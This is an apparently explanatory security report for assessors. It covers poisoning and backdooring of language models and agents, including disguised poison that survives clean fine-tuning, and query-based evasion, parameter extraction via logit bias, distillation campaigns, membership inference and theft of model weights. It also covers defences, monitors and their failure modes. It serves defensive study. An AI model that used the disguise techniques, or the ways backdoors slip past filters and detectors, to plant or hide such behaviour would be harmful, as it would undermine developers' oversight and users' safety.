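*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible reason why a small amount of poisoned data can be enough, worked out for a network with a single artificial neuron. As the poisoned share π of the data shrinks, the attacker needs a stronger trigger. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the model uses fixed features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it learns its own. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong with fixed features, but only 10 times as strong with learned ones. Whether this holds for large networks is still open.

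The figure of 250 doesn't hold for every attack. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in an agent. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in Anthropic's finding, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

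Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own backdoors. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens with documents that stated the backdoor rule as an ordinary technical fact, then put the models through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for agents with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent did so on 10.5% of prompts.

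That much poison is roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4%. A backdoor that has to survive further training and produce a working command seems to need much more poison than one that produces gibberish.

Graf and colleagues got a different result for model size. They planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest models kept about 40% of the effect and their largest kept less than 15%. Planting a mild preference is very different from planting a fixed command, so it remains unclear whether the effects of poisoning generally persist more in larger models.

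### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to protect a model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even help the attacker. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from such data when another copy of itself produced it. However, a second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German.

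The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

They saw the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. At first the patch made the classifier call other digits 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

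Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link the German to the task and largely ignore the name. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

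L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 76%.

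Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments fine-tuned two small language models on poison the researchers had made themselves, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining. The effect also depends on the clean data, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German at all. Still, a developer who screens a supplier's dataset by training a test model on it alone could miss data that does harm.

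### Asking for a number instead of a share

In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison a 13-billion-parameter model. Even 1% of the training data for a model that size would be about 1.5 million documents of the same length. If a checklist asked the developers, "Can an attacker control a large share of the training data?", they would answer no, and the tree would wrongly show poisoning as impossible.

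Poisoning a larger share of the training data isn't always more dangerous. When Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied how many were poisoned, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

A better question would be, "Could one outsider get 250 records into any source we train on?" The specialist has to set the number for the kind of model and behaviour, and should set it low, since attackers may find poison that works with fewer records than researchers have needed. The answer will nearly always be yes for models trained on the open web, so the question doesn't help to rank them against each other. The specialist can then ask, for each source, who can write to it, whether their text would survive the filters, and whether the developers could trace a record to its origin. Because of Clarke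 and colleagues' result, the specialist should also ask about the combined dataset, not only each supplier's part.

### Countermeasures that remove the condition

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for every image, developers can discard images that have changed since, which completely prevents the expired-domain attack. The maintainers of six datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

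Rejecting files that don't match their hashes can discard much of a dataset. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites routinely resize or re-encode pictures. Hash checks also can't detect poison that was already in the data when the maintainer computed the hashes. Similarly, a signature on a dataset or model shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher's data were clean.

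Carlini and colleagues suggest holding back each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Of the vandalism that editors eventually catch, they undo about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce an attacker's chance of getting a malicious edit into a snapshot but not eliminate it.

Provenance checks look at where each record came from. Graf and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, dropping user comments when extracting text from web pages. This would keep attackers from adding training text through comments if the software recognised every comment. The web as a whole has no trusted copy to compare against, and Carlini and colleagues call any choice of trusted domains "ad-hoc at best".

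Closed collection, in which a company gathers all its data itself, shuts out strangers but not employees or contractors. It also has to cover every stage of training. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor survived even though all the data after pretraining was clean. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own private data therefore hasn't ruled out an attacker who can influence training. A system that learns from its users is easier to close off. If the bank in the earlier example had been retraining its classifier on applicants' uploads, it could stop, though the classifier might then miss new kinds of forgery.

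Vetting suppliers reduces the number of people who could tamper with a model, but someone still has to check the suppliers' own data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a summary of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet outside data and models.

### Countermeasures that harden

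Filters look for records that seem out of place, but Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read like normal technical writing. A filter would also have to catch almost all of them when a few hundred are enough for the attack to work. An attacker can disguise poisoned examples this way without weakening the attack. With the largest agent and the file-path trigger, examples written like technical text had a 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for obvious imitations of a conversation.

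Some filters come with a mathematical guarantee. The filter in *RPP* (2026) is guaranteed to detect a poisoned example if the trigger changes the input by more than a certain amount. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller triggers, but attacks tested with them mostly had limited success in planting a backdoor.

Developers can also defend against poisoning by having a model rewrite the training text, as *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed odd-looking poison such as gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language survived.

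Robust training methods try to keep a model's overall error low despite some poisoned data. This helps against general poisoning, but even a very low overall error is little evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the model can still misbehave on the rare inputs that contain a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, while Hu and colleagues' survived it, so a developer can't rely on it to remove backdoors.

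Testing the finished model is often the only option for a company that bought it. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the parameters and works best on small models. The other searches for an input that acts as a trigger. It has been more successful but needs a lot of computing. They consider neither approach adequate for large language models and report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure it's gone.

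*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding triggers on about 800 backdoored language models. The tester had each model's parameters and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that construct a trigger step by step never found the real one. Trying each trigger on a list of about 24,000 candidates found the real one wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure the list includes it, especially if it is a phrase or a topic instead of a single word.

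Operators can also watch what the model does. The detector in *SilentCall* caught every backdoored action in its test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones. At that rate, 10,000 harmless actions would produce about 173 false alarms, which is a lot if a person has to check each one.

Hu and colleagues consider controlling an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. They recommend running agents in an isolated environment with few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures don't require anyone to know the trigger, but they work best when the harmful action is easy to recognise, such as downloading a program from an unknown server. A backdoor that made an agent write subtly insecure code would be much harder to catch this way, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant one as durably.

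## What can an attacker do who can query the model, see its outputs or train a copy?

An attacker with no influence over training can still attack the finished model by using it. The attacker's options depend on four conditions: being able to send an input, being able to send many, seeing the output in some detail, and having data or a public model good enough to make a surrogate. Assessors often reduce these to one question, "Can outsiders query the model?", but an attacker may have some of these without the others. For example, a spam filter accepts email from any stranger but doesn't show the sender a score.

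| Condition | Evasion | Model extraction | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an input | Delivers an adversarial example prepared elsewhere | Too little on its own | Tests one record, if the output is visible |
| Send many inputs | Allows trial and error | Collects examples for training the copy | Tests many records, or many variants of one |
| See the output | Shows whether each attempt came closer | Supplies the answers that the copy learns to imitate | Shows how confidently the model handles the record |
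| Have similar data or a similar public model | Allows preparation on a surrogate | Supplies realistic inputs to send | Shows how models treat records they have seen |

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and groups those with similar conditions. It distinguishes three levels of output: scores for every class, scores for the top few classes, and the top label alone. An assessor should add a fourth, where the attacker sees only what the system does afterwards. For example, an attacker can't see the output of a victim's malware detector, but if the malware connects back to the attacker, it has evidently got past the detector.

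### Evasion by trial and error

The fast gradient sign method needs a gradient that only someone with the model's parameters can compute. An attacker who can see the scores can estimate it instead, by changing one feature of the input slightly in each direction and observing how the error J changes:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ changes only feature i. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so estimating a single gradient would take 301,056 queries. Suya and colleagues describe later attacks that need fewer queries because they change many features at once in random directions, or search at random without estimating a gradient.

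If the model returns only a label, most small changes to the input don't change the output, so the attacker starts from an input that already gets the desired label. To make a classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat, the attacker takes a picture of a cat and blends in the dog until the label changes. By halving the gap with each query, the attacker can locate the boundary where the label changes to within 1/1,024 of the distance between the two pictures in ten queries. The attacker then makes small random changes near the boundary to find which directions keep the label "cat", and uses them to move closer to the dog picture.

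Hiding the scores therefore slows evasion but does not make it impossible. The bank in the earlier example planned to give applicants a decision but no score. A decision is a label, so condition L, that applicants learn whether a document passed, still holds.

Suya and colleagues also built the best attack they could for the case where the attacker sees the top few scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. Showing scores can't make a model safer, since an attacker can always ignore them. The result instead reflects how much more work researchers have put into label-only attacks, so published success rates are a poor guide to how much protection an owner gains by hiding scores.

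### Evasion without querying the target

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target until the attacker delivers the finished input. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used one against commercial models that read images. They began with an ordinary picture x and a second picture t, whose content they wanted the model to see in the first. They then looked for a small alteration δ that maximises

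cos(f(x + δ), f(t)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is a surrogate's numerical summary of a picture and ε limits the size of the alteration. The cosine is highest when the two summaries point in the same direction. An earlier version of the attack compared one random crop of each picture at a time, but the gradients from successive crops were almost unrelated, so the alteration improved only erratically. Zhao and colleagues averaged the gradients over several crops and made some other changes. Success rose from 40% to 60% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

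These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which tests a similar attack, cautions that a model's response can match the target picture and still retain details of the original. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.8, the best method in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 17.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 25% to 31% on four Claude and Gemini models. In *JECA^2* (2026), an attack designed for models that detect faked images succeeded only 11.9% to 18.2% of the time on three older general-purpose models, compared with 2.7% for random noise.

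Even the lower success rates could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has an 18% chance of success, the attacker needs five or six attempts on average. A cap of 20 uploads would rarely stop the attacker, but barring a customer after one suspicious document might.

An attack's success also depends on which surrogate the attacker uses. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested altered images meant to make AI agents break price limits. Attacks prepared on one surrogate succeeded on GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Using both raised the figure to 41%, and adding more raised it only to 45%. In a separate test on image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on the public encoder CLIP but only 39% to 52% on three others. A checklist should therefore ask whether the product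 contains a publicly available component, which developers can answer more easily than whether an outsider could build a good surrogate.

Attackers can also combine the two approaches, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. The attacker prepares an input on a surrogate and finishes it with queries to the target, or uses the target's answers to improve the surrogate. A query limit that would stop pure trial and error may still allow enough queries for a hybrid attack.

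### Recovering part of a production language model

Model extraction can aim for a copy that does the same job about as well, or for one that matches the original on every input. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) took the first approach with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. The researchers trained public models to imitate ones that OpenAI and Cohere sold through paid interfaces. They point out that an attacker could use such a copy as the surrogate in an evasion attack, to write passages that the original would rank highly in searches.

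Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual parameters from several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers, g, by a matrix W to give one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g

The model then converts the logits z into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h, also called the model's width. For instance, GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while Meta's LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. All the lists of logits a model can produce therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions.

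An attacker who collects lists of logits for enough different prompts finds that each new list is a linear combination of earlier ones. On a public model with a width of 2,048, this happened after about 2,048 prompts, which revealed the width. The same lists also give the matrix W up to an unknown h-by-h transformation.

No provider showed users the logits directly. OpenAI's interface did show the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. If the attacker adds a large bias B to an unlikely token i, it appears among the top five next to the normally likeliest token R. Their displayed log-probabilities, yᵢ and y_R, then give the difference between the original logits:

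zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The attacker recovers the whole list by repeating this across the vocabulary. Finding the width of OpenAI's small ada model took fewer than 2 million queries and cost $1, and recovering the full matrix took fewer than 20 million and cost $4. Carlini and colleagues also found the width of one version of GPT-3.5 for $200. They estimated that recovering its matrix would cost $2,000, but didn't extract it. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer.

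The attack also worked when the provider hid all log-probabilities. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The most precise version took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, or about 15 times as many.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. Removing the logit bias would have stopped it, but developers use the feature to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest either replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses, or blocking queries that use both the bias and the log-probabilities. Blocking those queries would make the attack harder but not prevent it, because the slower version would still work.

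### Distillation of commercial models

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is called model extraction when a competitor does it without permission. The student can be trained on the teacher's text alone, without its scores.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports a later accusation that Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. It also reports that Google described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries. In September,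 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
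| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic made these counts and attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House statement from April. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The advisory also lists Claude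 Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's release of that model in September 2025.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials in talks in July called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The investigation notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work considered it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

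For someone assessing a particular model, the number of answers a student model needs matters more than the dispute over how much distillation helped China. That number depends on what the student has to learn. The same investigation describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train an Alibaba model. An assessor who asks whether an outsider could collect a million answers would miss a project of this size.

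The campaigns also expose a gap in the bank's extraction tree, which was Q AND L: the attacker can send many queries and see the results. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A more complete tree is

Extraction = (Q AND L) OR T

where T means that the attacker can get a large collection of the model's answers from someone else. The provider can't settle T by looking at its own interface, because its customers, or companies that resell access, may be keeping the answers.

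### Membership inference

Models often give more confident answers on records they were trained on. *Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Yang, 2022) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker trains a model on data similar to the target's, so they know which records are in its training set. They then train a second model to distinguish the first model's outputs on those records from its outputs on new ones. To test a candidate record, the attacker submits it to the target and passes the output to the second model, which predicts whether the target was trained on that record.

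Yang tested the method on 12 image classifiers, made from three model designs and four datasets. Attackers who had part of the real training data did not do significantly better than attackers who had only similar data. Keeping the training set secret therefore gives little protection if an outsider can collect similar data. Membership inference worked better on models trained on more complex datasets, while extraction worked worse.

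An attacker who sees only labels can alter the candidate record little by little and measure how much change it takes to flip the label. Records that were in the training data tend to need larger changes. This method takes many queries for each record, whereas reading a score takes only one. Hiding scores therefore makes it hard to check a whole population, but may not protect one person the attacker particularly wants to investigate.

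An attacker can measure how well a language model predicts a passage. Low perplexity, which means the model predicts the passage well, may be a sign that the passage was in the training data. But a proverb is predictable anyway, so the attacker compares the result with another model's. Pretraining passages are usually hard to detect because most are used only once or a few times. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, so a model fine-tuned on letters from a company's customers is a greater risk to the company than a general model pretrained on the web.

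Experiments on language models can easily overstate how well an attacker can identify training data. If all the training passages in a test are older than the passages used for comparison, the attack may only be distinguishing old text from new.

Membership inference is also only one way to gather information about training data. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists five others, including inferring a person's attributes and extracting the data itself. An owner who has ruled out membership inference still has to consider these.

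### Limiting queries and checking accounts

A cap on queries works only if the provider can tell who is sending them. In the campaign that Lawfare describes, 25,000 accounts generated 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. If all the accounts were active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy office worker could match. At the later peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each, which is a lot for a person but not for a company's software. A cap low enough to block either rate of use would also block many honest customers.

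To address this weakness, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from unsupported countries, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes each new account more expensive to create, but attackers also use credentials stolen from real customers. One proxy network described in the February report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together.

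Query caps fail altogether if the attacker has the model on their own hardware. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model running in a protected area of a processor, which keeps its parameters secret but lets the device's owner send unlimited queries.

### Coarser, noisier or altered outputs

Providers also hide the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer, because it is especially useful for training a student. Anthropic shows a summary instead, with a coded reference that lets the model retrieve the full reasoning later. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full text in new sessions. Another company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger attack. A defence that blocks nearly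 every technique gives little protection if the attacker can test them all and repeat the ones that work.

With newer versions of Claude, new accounts cannot alter the earlier parts of a conversation that the hidden reasoning depends on. Honest developers lose some flexibility as a result, and anyone who reads only a summary will find it harder to check how the model reached its answer.

If a provider adds fresh random noise to the scores for each query, an attacker can send the same input k times and average the results. This reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so a hundred queries reduce it tenfold. If the provider instead returns the same noisy answer whenever an input is repeated, the attacker can make tiny changes to the input. Noise that never changes the top label does nothing against label-only attacks, and stronger noise gives honest users wrong answers. Carlini and colleagues say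 that enough noise on the logits would prevent their attack but could make the model less useful.

The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that models trained on those answers learn less. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, points out that the provider would do this without telling the user. Secrecy matters because, according to the agencies, the companies they accuse check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. But a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and not know to complain.

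### Monitoring queries

Individual requests in a distillation campaign often look harmless, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. This kind of monitoring can also catch label-only attacks, because they need many queries. It can't catch an attacker preparing a transfer attack, because that happens on the attacker's own computer.

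Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many customers when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of requests belong to attacks, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 900 from attackers and 990 from honest users. More than half of the flagged requests are innocent, which is a strong reason not to act on a single request. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts only when it is confident that they belong to a campaign.

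Attackers also adapt to monitoring. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have broken many proposed detectors of malicious queries. Anthropic reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It also reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's best-protected model and switched to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu's switch shows that safeguards can work, but also that a provider has to protect its older models if they have the same skills.

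### Hardening the model itself

Adversarial training doesn't depend on how the attacker found an adversarial example, so it can help against both trial-and-error and transfer attacks. It mainly protects against the kinds and sizes of alteration that the developers trained on, and it doesn't stop a competitor from collecting the model's answers.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

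P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Developers usually achieve it by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding noise. The formula puts a ceiling on membership inference, however many queries the attacker sends and however detailed the outputs are:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. If ε is 8, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that error rate, although the attack may still fail in practice. Smaller values of ε need more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, especially for rare kinds of records. The guarantee doesn't cover extraction or evasion.

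### When one defence undermines another

Defending a model against one attack can make another easier. AIST warns that adversarial training can increase the risk of membership inference. Similarly, among Yang's 12 image classifiers, those more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be less vulnerable to extraction. Making a model memorise less of its training data might therefore also make it easier to copy. This may not hold for other models, so an owner who cares about both risks should test for both before and after such a change.

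Monitoring can conflict with privacy. Carlini and colleagues explain that to stop an attacker from spreading queries over many accounts, a provider would have to track all users' queries in one pool, which creates a serious privacy risk. The bank's pool would contain applicants' payslips, and someone who broke into it would learn far more about those applicants than membership inference could reveal. The bank should therefore record only as much of each document as it needs to recognise repeated attempts, and delete the records once they are no longer useful.

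## What can an attacker do who obtains the model or part of it?

The bank's developers answered "no" when asked whether an outsider could have a copy of their model (condition M). An outsider could get a copy in several ways, and no single team is likely to know about all of them.

| How it happens | What the attacker gets | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the parameters, also called weights | The whole model | Anyone |
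| The owner fine-tuned a public base model | The base, without the owner's changes | The developers |
| The model ships inside an app or device | The whole model, if the attacker can unpack it | The app's developers |
| Someone steals the files, for example by hacking or bribery | The whole model | Security staff, if they notice |
| Someone leaks the design, or measures the hardware while the model runs | Part of the model, such as its architecture | Possibly nobody |

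Measurements of timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions are called side channels. Queries can also reveal part of a model, and they have revealed the last layer of several OpenAI models.

Stealing a large model saves the thief the cost of training it. The American research institute RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Puri (2026) finds that compression and other techniques have since made abilities that once required the largest models available on consumer devices. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time have already leaked irreversibly.

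### What possession adds

An attacker with the parameters can carry out white-box attacks, calculating exact gradients instead of estimating them through queries. The attacker can also practise in private for as long as they like and check that an input works before submitting it.

An attacker with a copy of the model can also retrain it. A language model learns to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning, so the attacker can fine-tune it again to comply. Filters that run separately on the provider's servers don't come with the stolen file. Google DeepMind (2025) says that access to the weights allows the removal of most safeguards, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

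In the attack trees, a "yes" to M therefore changes other answers. Someone with a copy of the model can send it unlimited queries and see every output, whatever limits the owner has set. Extraction is already complete, and membership inference needs only a candidate record. But a copy of the bank's model doesn't let a fraudster submit a payslip, so evasion still requires condition I. Someone with a copy of a language model can misuse it without access to the provider's system, so the provider can't monitor or ban them.

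### Models inside phone apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone could copy them from the installation package. The researchers identified encrypted model files by their entropy, a measure of how random the data look.

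Encryption often failed too, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models on their own device, searched the device's memory and recovered models from 66% of the apps they tried. Many developers license the same model from a specialist company, so the 18 distinct models the researchers recovered affected 347 apps. The researchers deliberately used simple techniques, so a skilled attacker could probably recover more.

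*THEMIS* (2025) reports a later search of 63,121 apps on Google Play, which found 403 apps containing 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The researchers extracted all the unencrypted models and 19 of the encrypted ones, compared with 7 using Sun and colleagues' method. The small share of encrypted models may be misleading because the search covered only one model format and relied on standard file names, and developers who encrypt a model may well rename it too.

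The researchers also put altered models back into 327 of the 403 apps, and the altered apps still worked. An attacker could do the same and then distribute the tampered app.

Some developers compile the model into the app's code instead of shipping it as a separate file. This makes the model harder to read, but an attacker can use a model without understanding it. *NeuroDeX* (2025), which presents a tool for reversing such compilation, describes an earlier tool that extracted models from apps and ran 82.73% of them. An assessor should therefore answer "yes" to M for any model on a customer's device, even if it is encrypted.

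### Systems built on a public base model

Even when a fine-tuned model is private, anyone can obtain the public model it was built from. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies an attacker who has the public model and the image to be altered, but doesn't know the fine-tuned model's parameters or architecture.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested how far such an attacker could get with CLIP, the public image encoder. CLIP divides a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers, f, for each patch p at each layer l. The attack looks for a small alteration δ to the picture x that minimises

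Σₗ Σₚ cos(fₗₚ(x + δ), fₗₚ(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The sum is lowest when CLIP's representation of every patch is as different as possible from that of the original. The limit on δ stops any colour value from changing by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people can hardly see. The attacker needs no queries, no labelled data and no model trained for the target's task.

The altered pictures fooled more than 20 models built on CLIP, including ones that outline objects, write captions or answer questions about images. They did more damage than pictures made using a model trained specifically to outline objects. The attack also worked on models whose encoder had a different architecture from the attacker's.

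The experiments covered only one family of base models, and the attack caused wrong answers but did not aim for a particular one. Such an attack would be enough against the bank, because its classifier has only two labels and a misclassified forged payslip would be labelled "genuine".

The bank's tree needs another condition, B, for a classifier built on a public base model:

Evasion = I AND (M OR (Q AND L) OR D OR B)

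This matters most in the version of the example where the classifier checked a form that only the bank issues. In that version, the bank could block evasion by making M, Q and D false. If the developers started from a public image model, the bank would also have to make B false.

### Knowing only the architecture

The architecture is the arrangement of a model's layers. An attacker who knows only the architecture can build a surrogate more similar to the target, but can't calculate the target's gradients. Hu, Gu and colleagues note that attacks often transfer poorly between models with different architectures, training data or objectives, but in their experiments a shared base model made up for much of the difference. Hiding the architecture therefore gives little protection if the base model is public.

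A thief needs the architecture to run stolen weights, and the safest assumption is that a determined attacker knows it. RAND says that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is much smaller and many more employees need to know it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that someone can give away some design ideas in a brief conversation. *THEMIS* cites researchers who worked out network architectures from electromagnetic emissions.

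### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Whether an attacker can steal a model depends on their resources and skills. RAND's 2024 scheme uses these to divide attackers into five classes, and matches each class to the level of security needed to stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
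| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights during use |
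| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. To build the scheme, RAND listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from stolen passwords to military takeover. Experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against a company with basic security. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the lowest three classes but feasible for at least one of the top two.

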